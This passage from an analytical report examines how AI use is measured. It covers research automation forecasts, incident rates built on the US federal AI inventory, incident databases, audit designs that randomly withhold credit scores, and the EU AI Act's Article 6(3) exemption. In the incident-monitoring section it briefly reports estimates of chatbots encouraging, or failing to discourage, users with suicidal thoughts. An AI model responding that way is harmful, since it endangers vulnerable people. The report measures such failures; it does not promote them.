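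We can learn almost nothing about the research route from evidence of shallow use at ordinary firms. If an AI laboratory had 5,000 staff who used AI for all 40 hours of their week, they would add less than five seconds to average weekly use across about 160 million American workers. A national survey could not detect that a laboratory had reorganised completely around its own tools, and Yotzov and colleagues' figure of 1.5 hours would look the same either way.

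Laboratories also have reasons to use AI more deeply than other firms do. Their staff build the tools, so they don't have to wait for a supplier, and much of their work is writing code, where AI has already changed how people work at other companies.

Faster research at a laboratory is weak evidence that work at a bank or a hospital will speed up. Computing capacity may also limit the research itself. Carollo and colleagues describe AI research as largely a matter of running many small experiments, and an agent that writes experiments faster does not add chips to run them on. Choosing which experiments to run may be another limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), experts gave two papers written by AI agents scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, and criticised poorly motivated experiments and impenetrable prose.

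Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. The result is also compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers can choose the questions while agents do most of the work that follows, so AI may speed up research considerably before it can do research alone. But the forecast for 2027 depends on agents that can choose the questions too.

### Observations that would separate the two views

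Productivity figures for 2026 cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect AI to have had little effect on the national total so far. Other measurements would be more useful for that.

| What to measure | If institutions set the pace | If AI can bypass them |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and kinds of use at the same firms each year | Slow growth, whatever models come out | Jumps within months of a better model |
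| Human review for each piece of agents' work | Stays the bottleneck | Falls, with no more failures than before |
| New firms with few staff | Gain customers about as slowly as earlier start-ups | Take a large share of sales from established firms |
| Open-ended research by agents | Experts go on rejecting it | Experts accept it, and laboratories keep up their faster pace |

ChatGPT Enterprise use grew faster in early 2026, a tentative sign that better models can raise use quickly. But code reviews took longer at companies that adopted agents, which suggests that human review is still the bottleneck.

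The claim that AI will soon automate its own research could also prove right while the claim that the economy will then change quickly proves wrong. If AI researchers outperform human ones by the end of 2027 but output per hour outside the technology industry still grows at about 2% several years later, Lifland and colleagues will have been right about AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor about the wider economy. If the research speed-up stalls, the fast forecast will have failed at its first step, and economic data will hardly be needed to test it.

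Outsiders will find the research result hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, and METR warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Hours of AI use at ordinary firms are not confidential, but few surveys measure them.

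## Risk estimates and audits that measure use

People who estimate the risk of AI need to know how much it is used, just as economic forecasters do. A simple risk estimate is a rate:

incident rate = harmful incidents ÷ opportunities for harm

Opportunities for harm are the decisions, conversations or hours of use in which a system could do damage. Few institutions publish counts of these, and using the number of deployments instead can make AI look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

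### One set of incidents, five rates

Suppose AI in American federal agencies caused 20 harmful incidents in 2025, a number invented for illustration. The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, which would give a rate of 5.5 incidents per 1,000 uses. But most of those entries describe systems that agencies were still developing or testing, or had given up. Perhaps 1,100 were in operation. If those systems caused all 20 incidents, the rate would be about 18 per 1,000, more than three times as high.

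The figure of 1,100 comes from subtracting Brookings' share for pre-deployment and pilots and FedScoop's share for retired uses, so it is correct only if no entry is counted in both shares. No entry should be under OMB's definitions, because an agency that cancels a pilot has to list it as retired. If Brookings excluded retired entries from its calculation, the figure would be about 1,300. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses, which is an upper limit on either figure.

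The inventory also omits some systems that are running, including defence and intelligence systems and, as Brookings notes, AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. If 900 unlisted systems were in operation and some of the 20 incidents came from them, the denominator would rise to 2,000 and the rate would fall to 10 per 1,000. But an agency that forgets to list a system probably doesn't keep careful records of its failures either. If unlisted systems caused another 25 incidents that nobody recorded, the rate would be 22.5 per 1,000.

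| What counts as a system | Systems | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry on the list | 3,611 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Deployed or piloted | 1,818 | 20 | 11.0 |
| In operation | 1,100 | 20 | 18.2 |
| In operation, plus 900 unlisted | 2,000 | 20 | 10.0 |
| The same, with 25 unrecorded incidents | 2,000 | 45 | 22.5 |

Changes in the list also distort trends. If there had been 20 incidents in both 2024 and 2025, the rate per listed use would have fallen by about 40% because the list grew, even though more than a quarter of that growth came from NASA's change in reporting.

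None of these rates accounts for how much each system does. The tax agency's chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in one filing season, while a tool with a dozen users can have its own entry.

### Why an idle system still matters

Idle systems left out of the denominator still belong in the risk assessment, because staff can start using an installed tool much faster than an agency can buy a new one.

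Suppose each of the 1,100 operating systems is available for 1,000 decisions a year and officials consult it in 5% of them. Twenty incidents a year would then mean one for every 2,750 of the 55,000 consultations. If officials began consulting the tools in half of their decisions and the risk per consultation stayed the same, there would be 200 incidents a year, but the inventory would not change.

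The danger per consultation might also rise. Staff who have ignored a tool for years have had no practice spotting its mistakes, and most of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed misunderstood what their sentencing tool showed them. A new mandate or a better version could lead such people to trust a tool they don't understand. A deployment count is therefore a reasonable rough measure of how much AI an institution could start using, while the number of consultations measures the harm the AI could be doing now.

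### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Incident databases count AI mishaps but not how much AI is used, so they lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports on AI mishaps, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists wrote about it more. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field.

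Incident counts are uncertain as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of failures and attacks involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, counts a malware campaign as one record regardless of how many victims it had. It warns that its counts cannot show how common such incidents are, partly because people seldom report when safeguards work. News coverage also favours well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company that files with the SEC except Alphabet, but without usage figures nobody can tell whether OpenAI's products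 are more dangerous or just more widely used.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm and exposure separately and compares how fast each is growing. It uses direct measurements where they exist, otherwise combinations of partial sources, and expert judgement if neither is available. It gives no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a hundredfold.

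The main example is the number of conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reports in a news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | 8 | 77 |
| People harmed in those reports, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
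| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The raw count rose almost tenfold, but estimated harm rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues class the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. They give that label a probability of only 59%, with 32% for no clear classification and 10% for a worsening trend.

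The evidence for the estimate is thin. Mengesha and colleagues had no count of the conversations, so they multiplied estimates of the number of American chatbot users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. They then applied OpenAI's test results for how often its models respond badly to difficult conversations. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which the researchers extended to every other company's chatbots. Still, each assumption is explicit, so a better figure can replace any of them. The researchers also tried to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but failed because attackers don't report how often they try.

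Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, divided the history of an AI hazard into six phases, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. They inferred which phase self-driving cars were in from the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports, and compared the results with phases based on reports that California requires. Agreement was 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Self-driving cars get a lot of press, so media reports may be an even worse guide to systems that get less coverage, such as benefit checks.

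Mandatory reporting remains narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires companies that supply or use high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading AI developers and the most serious events. Companies already hold many of the usage figures that researchers lack, as OpenAI's 0.15% figure shows. In a note for the AI Incident Database, its founder warns that the field is probably at an impasse unless companies get their legal and engineering departments to work more closely together.

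### Checking a statement, a model or its use

An audit could supply some of the missing figures, but auditors often examine something else.

| What the auditor checks | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | GAO compared the tax agency's AI inventory with documents and interviews | Whether anyone uses the listed tools |
| A model | Students tested the accuracy and fairness of Pennsylvania's sentencing tool | Whether judges would look at it |
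| Use | Researchers compared Dane County judges' decisions with and without a risk score | Whether judges elsewhere would respond in the same way |

New York City's hiring law combines the first two, and nobody has to check what recruiters do with the scores.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained this tendency in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could rarely observe the work itself, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling it. A hospital could pass because it had a procedure for reviewing care, whether or not care improved. Power argued that such audits reassure the public but reveal little.

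Power described two ways audits go wrong. An organisation may set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which is a form of decoupling. Or staff may reshape their work around what auditors can check, which Power called colonisation. Both can happen with AI audits. In Pennsylvania, an auditor who checked only that risk scores existed would find a good record even if judges ignored them. If the auditor counted how often judges opened the scores, some judges might open them just to raise the count.

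Power's book interprets a trend and does not measure how often audits fail. Checking statements can still be worthwhile, as GAO showed when it found the tax agency's missing tools. But his argument is a good reason to base an audit on evidence that an institution cannot produce by filling in forms.

### What an audit of use would collect

The bank with the credit score should begin its audit before loan officers see the tool. For a few months, it calculates and stores the score for every application without showing it to officers, then checks how often their decisions agree with it. Without that baseline, agreement after launch could be mistaken for reliance, as it could have been in Dane County.

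After launch, the bank keeps a consultation log that records which application the officer had open, when she looked at the score and when she entered her decision. The score should sit behind a click, because if it is always on the screen, the bank can't tell whether anyone read it. The log needs both times because an officer who opens the score after deciding has not consulted it. The extra click will put some officers off, so the log may show less use than a permanently visible score would get.

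In a random sample of cases, the officer also writes down a provisional decision before opening the score. Some English hospital trusts already require X-ray readers to finish their own assessment first. If the final decision differs from the provisional one, that is fairly direct evidence that the officer relied on the score. But writing down a provisional decision takes time, and people may stick to an answer because they have written it down, so the bank should not ask for one in every case.

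When an officer overrides the score, the bank records the officer's reason and, later, whether the borrower repaid. Experts then review a random sample of overrides without knowing what the score recommended. They also need to review a sample of decisions that followed the score, or they would miss cases in which an officer took bad advice.

The bank should also compare decisions before and after launch, separately for high and low scores and for different groups of applicants, since opposite changes can cancel out in the total. The comparison should run for several years, because an early effect can fade, as it did in Kentucky.

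A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from a recession or a new head of credit. For that the bank has to withhold the score in a random share of cases. Suppose it handles 20,000 applications a year and hides the score in 10% of them. Officers agree with the hidden score 70% of the time and with the visible score 74% of the time. If the score only moves decisions towards its own recommendation, it changed 4% of them. If the log shows that officers opened it in 40% of cases, the share of consultations that changed a decision is

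*r* = 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 10%.

Withholding the score in 10% of cases would let the bank reliably detect a shift of about three percentage points in a year. Withholding it in half of cases would lower the smallest detectable shift only to about two points.

Officers may learn how the score treats certain applicants and imitate it when it is hidden, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Hiding the score for whole branches or weeks reduces this problem but requires more data. Withholding a tool that plainly helps is also hard to defend. LungIMPACT, the English chest X-ray trial, avoided much of that difficulty by varying only the alert.

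### Cost, surveillance and gaming

Random withholding need not be expensive. Dane County's staff assigned cases by the last digit of the case number, which cost almost nothing. Analysis costs more, but agencies could limit it to decisions with serious consequences. The federal inventory classifies 445 of its 3,611 uses as high-impact.

Small institutions make too few decisions to detect small shifts. A court with 200 relevant decisions a year that hid the score in half of them could reliably detect only shifts of about 18 percentage points or more. It would have to pool its data with other courts or rely on expert review.

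**Surveillance** is a more serious concern, because a log that shows when each officer opened a score also shows who works slowly and who disagrees with management's new tool. Judges could reasonably see such a record as a threat to their independence. European law may also restrict some of this monitoring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe an AI system that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The Commission treats this as profiling, which makes the checking system itself high-risk. A system that looks for unusual patterns in officials' past decisions without judging their performance may be exempt.

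An institution can make these audits less intrusive by replacing names with codes, giving managers only team totals, and keeping the data out of performance reviews. It should keep the coded individual records, because much of Kentucky's racial gap came from differences between judges, which team totals might hide.

Officers will game the log if managers turn it into a target. Withholding the score at random is harder to game, because an officer who opens the score and ignores it creates no difference between the cases with and without it. Officers could still create a difference by agreeing with every score they see, so the audit also has to check whether the decisions turned out well. Some institutions would want to show that the score has little influence, to escape regulation. An employer might tell recruiters to disregard the score during the audit month, which is a reason to withhold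 it at random all year.

### The European exemption

The EU AI Act lists eight areas in which AI can threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, including employment, essential services such as credit, and the justice system. A system intended for one of the specific uses listed under these areas is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, provided they meet at least one of four conditions:

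- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. National authorities can check the classification and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

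The exemption is narrow under the draft guidelines. A provider does not qualify just by adding a requirement for human involvement. A system that scores or ranks applicants does more than a procedural task, and one that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare the case. Employers A and B in the New York example would therefore both be using high-risk software in Europe. The bank's credit score for individual borrowers would be high-risk even if officers opened it in only 5% of cases. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk without being in use, because the provider must assess its intended use before it goes on sale.

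As of December 2026, the exemption does not yet apply because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed the rules for these high-risk systems, including Article 6(3), from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The guidelines are not binding while they are a draft. According to the newsletter article *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

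The July regulation kept the duty to register exempt systems but cut two items that the 2024 text required in each entry, a summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and a list of the countries where it is available. Authorities can still request the full assessment. The public will see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not its reasoning, and the register has no field for how much people use the system.

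### Influence tests without usage data

New York City's test and the federal "principal basis" test both depend on how much weight an output carries in practice. Without usage data, an outsider can check only what the institution wrote about that weight, so neither test is a reliable basis for oversight.

The European test avoids part of this problem by asking what a system is for, which can be answered before anyone uses it. The answer is clear for software that scores people but much less clear for tools near the boundary. Suppose a benefits office buys a search tool that finds fifty documents about a claim and lists them by relevance, and officials read only the first five. The draft guidelines count searching as preparatory but warn that ranking material can shape the assessment, and this tool does both. The provider has to classify the tool before it has any customers. The office could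 test whether the ranking affects its decisions by shuffling the order in a random share of cases, but the law does not require it to.

The exemption also removes evidence that could be used to check whether it was justified. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Neither requirement applies to exempt systems. If a provider wrongly decides that its search tool has no material influence, an authority that investigates two years later may find no logs.

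Regulators could combine the two approaches. They could presume that any system which scores, ranks or makes recommendations about people is covered, as the draft guidelines nearly do, and exempt an institution only if it shows, by randomly withholding the system, that its decisions stay the same without it. The institution would have to repeat the test, because people can come to trust a tool they once ignored. Few would probably ask for the exemption, since an employer that found its software changed nothing could cancel the contract instead. Institutions with too few decisions to run the test would stay covered, and some would pay for safeguards on a tool that hardly anyone uses.
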